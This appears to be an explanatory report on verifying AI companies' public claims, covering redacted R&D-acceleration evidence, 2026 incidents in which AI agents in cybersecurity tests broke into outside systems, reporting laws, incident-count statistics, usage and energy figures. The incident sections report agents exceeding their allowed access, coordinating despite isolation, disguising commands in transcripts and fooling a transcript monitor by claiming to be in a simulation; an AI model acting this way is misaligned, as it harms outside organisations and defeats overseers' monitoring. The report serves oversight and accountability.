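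In July, METR researcher Thomas Kwa tried to estimate the productivity of Anthropic's researchers from public data. Anthropic had said that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's output under every economic model he tried. He assumed that each line of code was as good and as concise as before, and others at METR disagreed with him. Outsiders can sometimes test a company's claims against its other published figures, as Kwa did, but his check was not fully independent because the starting figure also came from Anthropic.

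### Reasons for removing the evidence

METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. But in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR said that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence it found most informative. The report includes a table showing which important evidence METR could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed.

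Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to develop AI faster. If faster AI development is dangerous, publishing those details could increase the risk METR was assessing.

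A company could give the same reason for removing evidence that was merely embarrassing, and readers could not tell the difference. METR reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and said that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

Readers have to trust METR on some questions much more than on others. They can see its analysis of the index and dispute the assumptions. METR also found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or computing power, that would soon stop the acceleration. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding, so outsiders cannot check whether METR missed a bottleneck. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were also unsure how to interpret much of the hidden evidence, and another evaluator might have reached a different conclusion from it.

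Anthropic had faced a similar problem when it explained a sudden improvement in its model Mythos Preview. It credited human researchers, not AI assistance, and said it had interviewed the people involved. The blog post *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the company's admission that this was its most direct evidence and the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly". Outside reviewers received more detail than the public did.

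METR's finding of a large acceleration is somewhat more credible because it went against what some of its own researchers had expected. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had also expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. The finding would be more credible still if a second group examined the unredacted evidence without first seeing METR's answer. Mowshowitz accepted the redactions as necessary to get the assessment at all, but wanted Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full version. If Congress kept the evidence confidential, someone outside the company could then check METR's conclusions without competitors learning how Anthropic had sped up its research.

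## Incident counts: what companies disclosed, and what others found first

Unlike a test, last year's incidents can't be run again, so a count of them depends on what the company noticed and what it chose to publish:

published incidents = actual incidents × share noticed × share of those published

Two companies can therefore publish the same count for very different reasons:

| | Company A | Company B |
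|---|---|---|
| Actual incidents | 50 | 5 |
| Noticed | 10 (20%) | 5 (100%) |
| Published | 5 (50%) | 5 (100%) |

If Company A improves its monitoring and notices 40 of its 50 incidents, but still publishes half of those it notices, its count will rise from 5 to 20 even though the actual number of incidents hasn't changed. Oil companies had the same problem when they began to measure their methane emissions.

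A count of zero can mean that nothing happened, that the company noticed nothing, or that it kept quiet.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and a British government institute each disclosed that AI agents had acted against real people or organisations during cybersecurity tests. How these events became known shows how much an incident count can leave out.

### Hugging Face noticed first

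Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. On 16 July it announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that autonomous AI agents had broken into part of its systems. The company had stopped the intrusion, recorded more than 17,000 actions and informed law enforcement, but did not know whose model was responsible. As with the illegal CFC-11 emissions, the first public evidence came from outside the organisation that caused the problem.

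The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. In its technical report, OpenAI dated the intrusion to 11–13 July. On 17 July the company contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. On 19 July, monitoring software flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's research computers. Staff investigated and found Hugging Face login credentials among the agents' files, and they told Hugging Face on 20 July. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the same credentials after the break-in, and had also seen the name of an OpenAI server in its records. Because the two companies had kept their records separately, the match was strong evidence of a connection. OpenAI announced the connection on 21 July, ten days after the intrusion began.

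OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents, and found cases of agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. On 27 June an alert led staff to one of the cybersecurity tests, but those on call advised that stopping it was unnecessary. On 5 July staff discovered that agents had taken control of an internal server. They took the server offline, added protections and resumed the tests two days later. OpenAI acknowledged that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. Its staff had noticed the events but had not recognised how serious they were, so even an honest count at the end of June might have left them out.

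OpenAI's first account was more flattering than the later one. In its 21 July announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is true of the 19 July alert, but it concerned OpenAI's own computers, and staff needed Hugging Face's help to confirm the connection to the intrusion there. KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, reported that Hugging Face had shut down the intrusion days before OpenAI made that connection. A week after the announcement, OpenAI added that its agents had used accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more during other tests.

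### What METR was asked to investigate

OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another.

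The researchers planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. After they told the company that its data were incomplete, it gave them a fuller set on the last visit. They had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, but a small part of the relevant activity was still missing. There was too much material to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which often made mistakes.

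They also found that in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had disguised some of their own commands. All the examples they saw were small. But a company that counts incidents by searching transcripts has to assume the transcripts are accurate, and here the agents had altered some of them.

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the warnings in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own computers. It also excluded the company's handling of the incident. Wijk and colleagues could therefore examine one known incident closely, but could not say how many others there had been. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, METR wants outside investigators to also investigate the causes of such incidents, which it thinks could take weeks or months.

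### Anthropic's old transcripts

Anthropic started looking for similar incidents on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 test runs. By 24 July, staff had found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July.

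The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything. A public software registry had automatically removed a malicious file from one of the runs after about an hour, but this did not lead anyone to Anthropic. Before the search, Anthropic could honestly have reported zero incidents of this kind, and surveying the victims would not have revealed the error.

The search also missed an incident. It covered only the runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet, much as nuclear inspectors in Iraq had checked only the declared buildings. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR to review, staff found another set of runs with internet access, which included a fourth incident that had happened in January.

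Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. This is much better evidence than the first search that the count is complete, but it doesn't rule out less serious incidents. Anthropic also ran the search itself and decided what counted as serious.

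Anthropic also tested whether its newer monitoring software would have caught the three incidents from July's announcement. The monitors that can block an agent while it is working caught them reliably. But one set that reads transcripts afterwards would have missed the incident that worried Anthropic most, because it treated the model's statement that it was in a simulation as true.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because a setup error had given the models internet access. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. Anyone sorting incidents by cause in July would have misclassified these. Anthropic has since given METR wide access for an independent investigation, including transcripts from outside the incident periods.

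### A government test and a leak

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, caught its own incident sooner. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system and stopped all related tests within about an hour. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, says agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations since 25 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The actions occurred in 10 of 122 test runs, and AISI found no resulting harm.

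AISI discovered the incident through its general security software, as it had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. It then began checking old tests for anything it had missed. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported that about 40,000 transcripts were scanned. Anthropic could not have found this incident by searching only its own tests, because AISI had run the model. A provider's incident list can therefore be incomplete even if the provider has searched all its own records.

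Meta's incident reached the public through a leak. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, cited unnamed sources who said the company's Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into another company's systems. Meta then confirmed that a model had exploited a flaw in an outside service, according to Shepparton News, an Australian newspaper. A letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) dates Meta's disclosure to 5 August. Irregular, an outside testing company, had worked on this test and on the ones in which Anthropic's incidents occurred. Such a contractor's records could be a useful cross-check because they cover several providers.

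For the other incidents, the delays were:

| Incident | When it happened | How the tester found it | Time from start to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | An alert, then a comparison with the victim's records | 10 days |
| Anthropic, earliest of the first three | April | A search of old transcripts | 3 to 4 months |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | Gathering transcripts for METR | At least 7 months |
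| AISI | 25–28 July | A security alert | 1 to 5 weeks |

*AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026), which advocates a system of licensed outside verifiers, argues that the public knew about the companies' incidents only because the companies had chosen to disclose them. This is somewhat overstated, because Hugging Face had already announced its break-in and journalists had the Meta story before Meta confirmed it. But it is true of Anthropic, whose incidents might have stayed unknown if it had not searched its records and disclosed the results.

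### Eighty losses of control

These numbers are also hard to add up because each organisation counted differently. OpenAI described one incident involving hundreds of agents. Anthropic counted four incidents in seven test runs. AISI counted one incident with 19 actions in ten runs, so its total is 1, 10 or 19 depending on whether the unit is incidents, runs or actions.

California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI recently admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also says the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and sent only public material and a few dozen redacted messages describing some of them. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) also reports the accusation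 that OpenAI obstructed the state's investigation.

These are allegations, and they don't necessarily contradict OpenAI's statement in late July that it had not found any other activity as severe or as large in scale as the Hugging Face intrusion. The 80 alleged events could all have been smaller, or some could have happened after that statement. Without the list, outsiders can't tell how many involved another organisation's computers and how many were an agent briefly reaching a website it should not have.

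### What the laws require

Three laws require AI developers to report some incidents, or soon will. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act is due to follow in January 2027. The EU AI Act has applied to the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets more precise reporting deadlines for the companies that signed it.

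| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Death or injury from a loss of control or from stolen or altered model weights; catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer | Largely the same as California | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; violations of fundamental rights; serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
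| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| What the public sees | An anonymised yearly summary | A yearly report from the office | No regular list of incidents |
| Routine check for missing incidents | None | None | None, though the AI Office can demand documents |

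The Hugging Face intrusion shows how narrow California's definition is. According to the law firm Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the intrusion caused neither. Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, and OpenAI's agents did disguise some of their commands. But according to the law firm Goodwin (2025), the deception must also demonstrate a "materially increased catastrophic risk". The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. OpenAI could reasonably argue that the intrusion did not meet that test, and the company makes the first judgment about whether to report.

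The EU's Code is broader, giving signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, which would probably include a break-in like this one. But the AI Act covers models that a company places on the European market, and the model mainly responsible for this intrusion was an internal prototype.

A larger weakness is that California's 15-day deadline starts only when the developer discovers the incident. If one of Anthropic's April incidents had met the legal definition, a report on 8 August would have been on time, more than three months after the event, because Anthropic discovered it on 24 July. If Anthropic had never searched its transcripts, the 15 days would never have started. A company that monitors its agents closely therefore takes on more reporting duties than one that doesn't.

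The laws partly make up for this. California requires large developers to publish how they identify and respond to incidents. The EU's Code asks companies to look for incidents in outside sources such as news reports and incident databases. According to the text of the California law published by Sidley, the state must also set up a way for the public to report incidents. The law also protects employees who report safety risks. These channels can reveal an incident that a company left out, but only if it is known to someone outside the company or to an employee willing to speak.

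Outsiders will learn little from the incident reports filed under California's SB 53, because the state keeps them confidential. The state's emergency office will send its first anonymised summary to the governor and legislature in 2027, according to the law firm O'Melveny. There seems to be no public record of any report by early December 2026, though the state may have received some.

There also seems to have been no penalty for failing to report. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the National Law Review. In February a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by not following its own safety framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, but the complaint was not about a missing incident report. OpenAI disputed the accusation, and the attorney general's office would not tell Fortune (2026) whether it was investigating. The first page of the November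 lawsuit cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53.

Officials have mostly asked about incidents they had already heard of. For example, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and counterparts in other states wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face intrusion on 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI announced its involvement.

### Cruise, Tesla and compulsory crash reports

American regulators have more experience requiring incident reports for automated cars. Since June 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report certain crashes in which an automated driving or driver-assistance system was on within 30 seconds of the impact. In 2025, NHTSA extended the deadline for reporting the most serious crashes from one day to five. It publishes data on individual crashes, although companies can ask it to withhold some details.

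On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA on time, but its first reports did not mention the dragging. A count of reported crashes would not have revealed the omission.

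The car's video showed the dragging, but California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that Cruise had not shown it that footage at their first meeting and that the department had learned of the dragging from another government agency. Cruise said it had played the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that a poor internet connection might have kept officials from seeing the video clearly, and that staff who knew about the dragging did not point it out. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

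Cruise later paid $1.5 million to NHTSA, $500,000 as a criminal fine for submitting a false report, and $112,500 to California's utilities regulator. The total of about $2.1 million was small for a company on which General Motors had spent billions. Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

In August 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry after finding that Tesla had submitted many crash reports several months late, some in a single batch. Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed. NHTSA said it would also check whether any earlier crashes were still unreported.

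An earlier NHTSA investigation had shown why Tesla might not know about all its crashes. Its cars mostly sent crash data to the company when an airbag or a similar safety device went off. In April 2024 the agency compared this with national crash records and found that airbags deployed in only 18% of crashes reported to police. If Tesla's crashes were typical, the data from its cars would miss most of them. Tesla also heard about some crashes from customers and lawsuits, so it probably knew about more than 18%. But the police records let the agency see that Tesla's data had a large gap without finding each missing crash.

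Outside records can also show that a reporting rule defines incidents too narrowly. In 2023, San Francisco's fire department logged more than 50 cases of driverless cars getting in the way of its crews. A crash register leaves out cases where a car blocks a fire engine without hitting anything.

AI incidents usually leave less evidence for outsiders to find than car crashes do. After a serious crash there is often a damaged car, a witness and a police report. Two of the organisations that Claude broke into had not noticed the break-ins.

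### Estimating how many incidents both lists missed

With two independent lists of incidents, an analyst can estimate how many are missing from both. The method, known as capture-recapture, comes from counting wild animals. Biologists catch and mark some fish, release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose a provider lists 40 incidents, outsiders list 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The provider's list contains 12 of the outsiders' 30, or 40%. If those 30 are typical of all incidents, the provider has listed 40% of the total, and its 40 incidents imply that there were 100:

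estimated total = provider's list × outsiders' list ÷ incidents on both = 40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100

The two lists together name 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different incidents, so about 42 of the estimated 100 are on neither. The estimate is rough because only 12 incidents are on both lists. A standard 95% confidence interval for the total runs from about 65 to 130, and it accounts only for chance.

The method assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that an incident on one list is no more or less likely than any other to be on the other. This is unlikely for AI. A break-in that shuts down a well-known website will probably appear on both lists, while an agent that quietly reads a stranger's files may appear on neither. Suppose there are really 250 incidents, of which outsiders have a chance of seeing only 50:

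| | Actual incidents | On the provider's list | On the outsiders' list | On both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible to outsiders | 50 | 20 | 30 | 12 |
| Visible only to the provider | 200 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 250 | 40 | 30 | 12 |

The lists have the same sizes and overlap as before, so the formula still gives 100, although the true total is 250. When the same incidents tend to appear on both lists, the overlap is too large and the estimate is too low. The estimate can also be too high, for example if outsiders record only incidents that the provider has not disclosed.

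Copying causes the same problem in a more extreme form. If outsiders copy 30 incidents from the provider's 40, the formula gives 40 × 30 ÷ 30 = 40, as if the provider had left nothing out. This is a danger with the existing public lists. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1633*, which covers the British incident, links to AISI's own report. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, also keeps a list, and its entry *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) is dated 6 August, the day after Meta's disclosure.

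The analyst also has to recognise when two entries describe the same event. The AI Incident Database dates the start of the British incident to 26 July, while AISI gives 25 July. That discrepancy is easy to resolve for a famous case, but harder for 80 brief descriptions with the names removed. If the analyst misses a match, the overlap shrinks and the estimate rises. In the example, missing half of the 12 matches would double the estimate to 200.

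Anthropic's two searches can be treated, roughly, as two lists. The first search and the chance discovery in August produced four incidents, and the wider search found the same four, so the formula estimates 4 × 4 ÷ 4 = 4 incidents in total. But AI agents did much of the work in both searches. If a model's claim to be in a simulation can mislead one agent, it may mislead another, and both searches would miss the same incident.

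Outsiders could instead reread a random sample of transcripts, as Gujarat's colleges rechecked a random sample of factory visits. That works well when false readings are common, but the four incidents involved only seven runs among about 481 million transcripts. To have a 95% chance of including at least one of the seven, the sample would need to cover roughly 167 million transcripts, about a third of the total. An outside checker would need to search for signs of trouble, as Anthropic did, preferably with different software.

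California's emergency office may be best placed to use capture-recapture, because it will receive reports from both developers and the public. It could match the two sets of reports before removing the names, then publish the size of each set and the overlap. The result would be more useful as a minimum than as an estimate of the true total, because it would still miss incidents that nobody outside the developers can see.

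## Usage figures: how many people use a system, for what, and at what energy cost

The record of how many people use a chatbot is almost entirely in the provider's logs, and the provider decides how to count them. This differs from AI incidents, where victims sometimes have their own record of what happened.

In autumn 2026, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) mentioned "our collective 1.2B weekly users". A month later Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced that its Gemini app had a billion users. Alphabet's earnings release gave no period for this count, but its presentation specified monthly active users, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. Someone who opens a chatbot on one day a month has about a one in four chance of being counted in a given week. OpenAI's monthly figure would therefore be higher than 1.2 billion, and its lead over Google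 larger than the gap between the two reported figures.

The two figures may also cover different kinds of products. 9to5Google (2025) took Google's figure for the previous year to mean only the standalone Gemini app, not the Gemini features inside other Google products. OpenAI's word "collective" doesn't specify which of its products count. Earlier in 2026, the company had announced that "our models" reached more than a billion "active users", according to CTV News. That sentence gave no period over which users were counted as active, and OpenAI's models also run inside other companies' software.

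### One log, three counts

Suppose a chatbot's log for four weeks looks like this:

| Account | Owner | Weeks in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana (personal) | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 2 | Ana (work) | 1, 2, 4 |
| 3 | Ben | 1 |
| 4 | Chloe | 3, 4 |
| 5 | Dan | 2 |

The provider could correctly report five users by counting the accounts used in the last month, four by counting the people who used the chatbot in that month, or two by counting only the people who used it in the last week. The provider could also leave Dan out if he used the chatbot only through a button in his email program.

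Providers often can't tell when two accounts belong to the same person. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI staff and academic economists, reports that OpenAI counted login details for people who were logged in and browser cookies for those who weren't. Someone who used ChatGPT on two devices without logging in would count twice. It is unclear whether Google counts a person with two accounts once or twice.

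### The 45 million threshold

In the European Union, a user count can have legal consequences. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms and search engines to publish their average monthly EU users at least every six months. A service with 45 million or more of these users, about 10% of the EU population, can be given extra duties, including assessing risks, undergoing independent audits and giving researchers access to data. It must then also pay an annual fee that rises with its number of users.

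The law counts a person as a user of a search engine only if they submit a query and see results from its index. OpenAI therefore publishes a figure for ChatGPT's search feature, not for ChatGPT as a whole:

| Date | Average monthly EU users of ChatGPT search |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | 11.2 million |
| March 2025 | 41.3 million |
| October 2025 (disclosed) | 120.4 million |
| April 2026 (disclosed) | 159.1 million |
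| September 2026 | 185.6 million |

The first two figures come from The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*. The latest comes from OpenAI's help page *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, where the company warns readers not to use the number for other purposes. The warning is reasonable because, as Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, search users are only some of the chatbot's users, so subtracting the figure from the 1.2 billion wouldn't show how many people use ChatGPT elsewhere.

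OpenAI's ChatGPT was far above the user threshold by October 2025, but the European Commission did not designate it as a "very large online search engine" until 31 August 2026. The unresolved question was whether a service that writes its own answers counts as a search engine, as Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) explained. In its designation, the Commission relied on the user figure that OpenAI had declared, according to *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. ChatGPT has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties.

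A provider has an incentive to report a large worldwide user count, which appeals to investors and advertisers, and a small European one, which can help it avoid fees and regulation. OpenAI's March 2025 European figure of 41.3 million was just below the regulatory threshold, but this is weak evidence of bias, especially since its next figure was almost three times as high.

The rules also allow two companies with identical traffic to honestly publish different user counts. The European Commission's *Questions and Answers on identification and counting of active recipients* (2023) tells providers to count a person once, even if they use several devices, but says the law does not permit tracking people to do this. Providers that can identify bots may subtract them but don't have to.

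### When the Commission doubts a number

The Commission does not have to accept a provider's figure. Article 33 of the DSA, which appears in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, allows it to request more information or use "any other information available". In either case, it must give the provider 10 working days to respond before designating it. A provider can't avoid designation by refusing to publish a count or failing to respond.

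The fashion retailer Zalando challenged this power in court. It sells its own goods and other sellers' goods on the same website, and only the sales by other sellers make it a platform under the DSA. Zalando claimed about 30 million users for that part, which it calculated from the value of those sales. But people can look at a product without buying it, and Zalando could not tell which of its more than 83 million visitors had seen other sellers' products. The Commission counted all of them, and the General Court allowed this, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal* (2025). A company that can't separate its users therefore risks having all of them counted, which gives providers a reason to keep better records.

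The messaging service Telegram was a harder case because it claimed only 41 million users in the EU. Engadget's *EU officials believe Telegram lied about user numbers to skirt regulation* reported that the Commission's research centre was trying to establish the true number. A spokesman said the Commission could check the accuracy of user data through its "own systems and calculations". The Commission did not explain how, so outsiders could not judge whether its method could distinguish 41 million users from 45 million.

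The Commission has also used outside estimates for a whole group of companies. To set the fees for 2023, it used data from SensorTower and Similarweb, two firms that estimate traffic to apps and websites, instead of the companies' own counts. TikTok sued, and in *TikTok Technology Ltd v European Commission* (2025), the General Court of the European Union agreed that the Commission had good reason to use one method for all the companies, because they had counted in different ways and some of their data were missing. But the court annulled the fee decision because the Commission had set out the method in the wrong type of legal act.

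The judgment did not establish that the outside estimates were accurate. To divide the fees, the Commission mainly needed to know each service's size relative to the others. Estimates that are 20% too low for every service would still give the right shares, but they could put a service with 50 million users below the threshold. The dispute continues, with Meta, Google, Amazon, TikTok and Stripchat challenging later fees, including the user figures behind them, according to MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026).

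### What people use chatbots for

Providers have also published studies of what their users do. Chatterji and colleagues drew on about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. Software first removed personal details. An AI model then read a message from each conversation, along with up to ten earlier messages, and labeled it by answering questions such as whether it was about work. The researchers saw only these labels.

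By June 2025, 73% of messages were unrelated to work, up from 53% a year earlier. Practical guidance, looking for information and writing made up nearly 80% of use. Programming accounted for 4.2%, and relationships and personal reflection for 1.9%. The study covered only adults on consumer plans, so it excluded the accounts that companies buy for their staff and probably understated use at work.

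To check the labels, the researchers had people classify about 150 messages from WildChat, a public collection of chats shared with users' consent. The model agreed well with people about whether a message concerned work, but poorly about whether the user was satisfied. The test is useful, but WildChat's users are not typical of ChatGPT's, and 150 messages are too few to test rare categories.

Small errors matter a great deal for rare categories. Suppose 2% of messages are about personal problems. If the classifier recognises 80% of these and wrongly adds 2% of all other messages, the study will report

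0.80 × 2% + 0.02 × 98% ≈ 3.6%

This is almost twice the true share, even though the classifier is right about nearly 98% of messages.

Anthropic's Economic Index, which began in February 2025, uses a similar system called Clio to match conversations with a US government list of work tasks. In the first report, 37% of the conversations matched computing and mathematical tasks. When Anthropic tested Clio on about 19,000 artificial conversations with known topics, it identified the right topics 94% of the time. Real conversations are messier, so its accuracy on them could be lower.

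The 37% and 4.2% figures could both be right, because Claude is popular with programmers, the categories differ, and the first index concentrated on tasks related to jobs. Anthropic publishes data on the totals, so outsiders can redo parts of its economic analysis, but they can't reproduce the totals because they can't read and relabel the private conversations.

Surveys are independent of the providers' logs, but they usually count people instead of messages. In a July 2025 poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, 16% of American adults said they had used AI for companionship. This could be consistent with OpenAI's figure of 1.9% of messages, because if 16% of users each devoted 12% of their messages to personal matters, those messages would be 1.9% of the total. The figures may also differ because the poll covered all AI products and asked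 about any past use. Looking for information ranked high in both sources, as the most common use in the poll and one of the three largest in OpenAI's study.

The Washington Post analysed 47,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had made public and found in November 2025 that about 10% involved emotional discussion, a higher share than OpenAI reports. People choose which chats to share, so the difference doesn't show that OpenAI's figure is too low. But outsiders can read these conversations and dispute how they were labelled.

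Web panels record what volunteers do on their own devices, so they don't rely on people's memories or the provider's logs. They are more useful for comparing chatbots than for finding out what people ask. The research firm Comscore estimated that Gemini's share of American prompts to seven assistants rose from 17% in January 2026 to 30% in June, while ChatGPT's fell from 70% to 50%. Rijo notes that Comscore did not disclose the size of its panels or the margins of error. The figures support Google's claim that Gemini is growing quickly, but they can't confirm that it has a billion users.

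### Energy per prompt

In August 2025 Google estimated that the median text prompt in its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity, about as much as a microwave oven uses in one second. Google's method was more complete than many earlier ones. It counted the AI chips, the ordinary processors and memory beside them, idle spare machines, and the data centre's cooling and other overheads. Counting only active AI chips would have given 0.10 watt-hours.

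Google's median of 0.24 watt-hours per Gemini prompt excludes the energy used to train the models, send data over the internet and run users' own devices. It also excludes prompts that produce images or video. Because the figure is a median, multiplying it by the number of prompts doesn't give Gemini's total energy use. Half the prompts used more, possibly much more. If nine prompts use 0.24 watt-hours each and one long research task uses 10, the median is still 0.24, but the average is about 1.2.

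OpenAI disclosed much less. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on his blog in June 2025 that the average ChatGPT query used about 0.34 watt-hours. He did not explain what counted as a query or which equipment the figure covered. The figure is an average, so it is not directly comparable with Google's median, though the two look close.

Researchers can measure the energy use of open models directly because they can run them on their own chips. For a 2025 investigation by MIT Technology Review, researchers measured the energy that the chips used and doubled it to allow for everything else. A typical reply took about 0.03 watt-hours with the smallest version of Llama 3.1 and 1.9 watt-hours with the largest. Google's and OpenAI's figures are plausible because they fall within this range, but so would a figure five times as high as OpenAI's. To narrow the range, outsiders would need to know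 the size of the company's model, the length of its replies and how many requests each chip handles at once.

A data centre's electricity meter offers a top-down check, like an aircraft measuring methane over an oil field. Chatterji and colleagues reported that users sent ChatGPT about 18 billion messages a week in July 2025. If each used 0.34 watt-hours, the service needed

18 billion × 0.34 Wh ÷ 168 hours ≈ 36 megawatts

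A single large AI data centre can draw several hundred megawatts, and the same site may train models, serve businesses and generate video as well as answer chatbot prompts. The site's electricity meter therefore gives only an upper limit on the energy used by those prompts. To calculate the energy used per prompt, an outsider would also need the company to disclose how it divided the electricity between these activities and how many prompts the site handled.

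Figures from 2025 are also a poor guide to current use, because AI agents can take many steps after one prompt. Rijo reports that traffic from software connected directly to Google's models rose from 7 billion to nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in a year, while the Gemini app's monthly users rose by 54%. This traffic is separate from the app, but it shows how quickly computing work can grow without a similar rise in users.

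### Which usage claims outsiders can check

| Claim | Outside evidence | What rests on the provider's word |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide users | Surveys and web panels | The exact total, and how it treats several accounts |
| EU users under the DSA | Traffic estimates, and data the Commission can request | The published count, unless the Commission disputes it |
| Purposes of use | Surveys and shared chats | The labels on private conversations |
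| Energy per prompt | Measurements of open models, and site electricity data | The number and length of prompts, and the energy assigned to them |

A random survey is probably the best outside check on a large user count. Suppose a provider claims 80 million weekly users in a country with 200 million adults. If 30% of 5,000 randomly chosen adults say they used the service in the past week, the survey implies 60 million users, with a margin of error of about 2.5 million. Chance would not explain the gap, but duplicate accounts, children or faulty memory might. The provider could test the first two explanations by publishing separate counts for adults and for people who were logged in. A survey is much less useful for telling whether a service has 44 or 46 million users, because errors in people's answers could easily be larger than the difference.

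## Who should choose and pay the auditors of AI companies

Outsiders can test some of an AI provider's claims with surveys, reruns and statistical checks, but checking most safety claims requires inside access, which the company has to grant. Six large AI companies have promised the White House that they will hire external auditors by the end of December 2026. Factories in Gujarat also hired their own auditors, and the auditors' readings became much more accurate once someone else chose and paid them.

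### The White House accord

President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord on 29 September 2026. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies promised "robust internal controls", an "independent external auditor" to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody had announced a way to enforce it.

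The commitments had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Create an in-house team that watches over model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
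| 31 December 2026 | Publish a timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for the controls |
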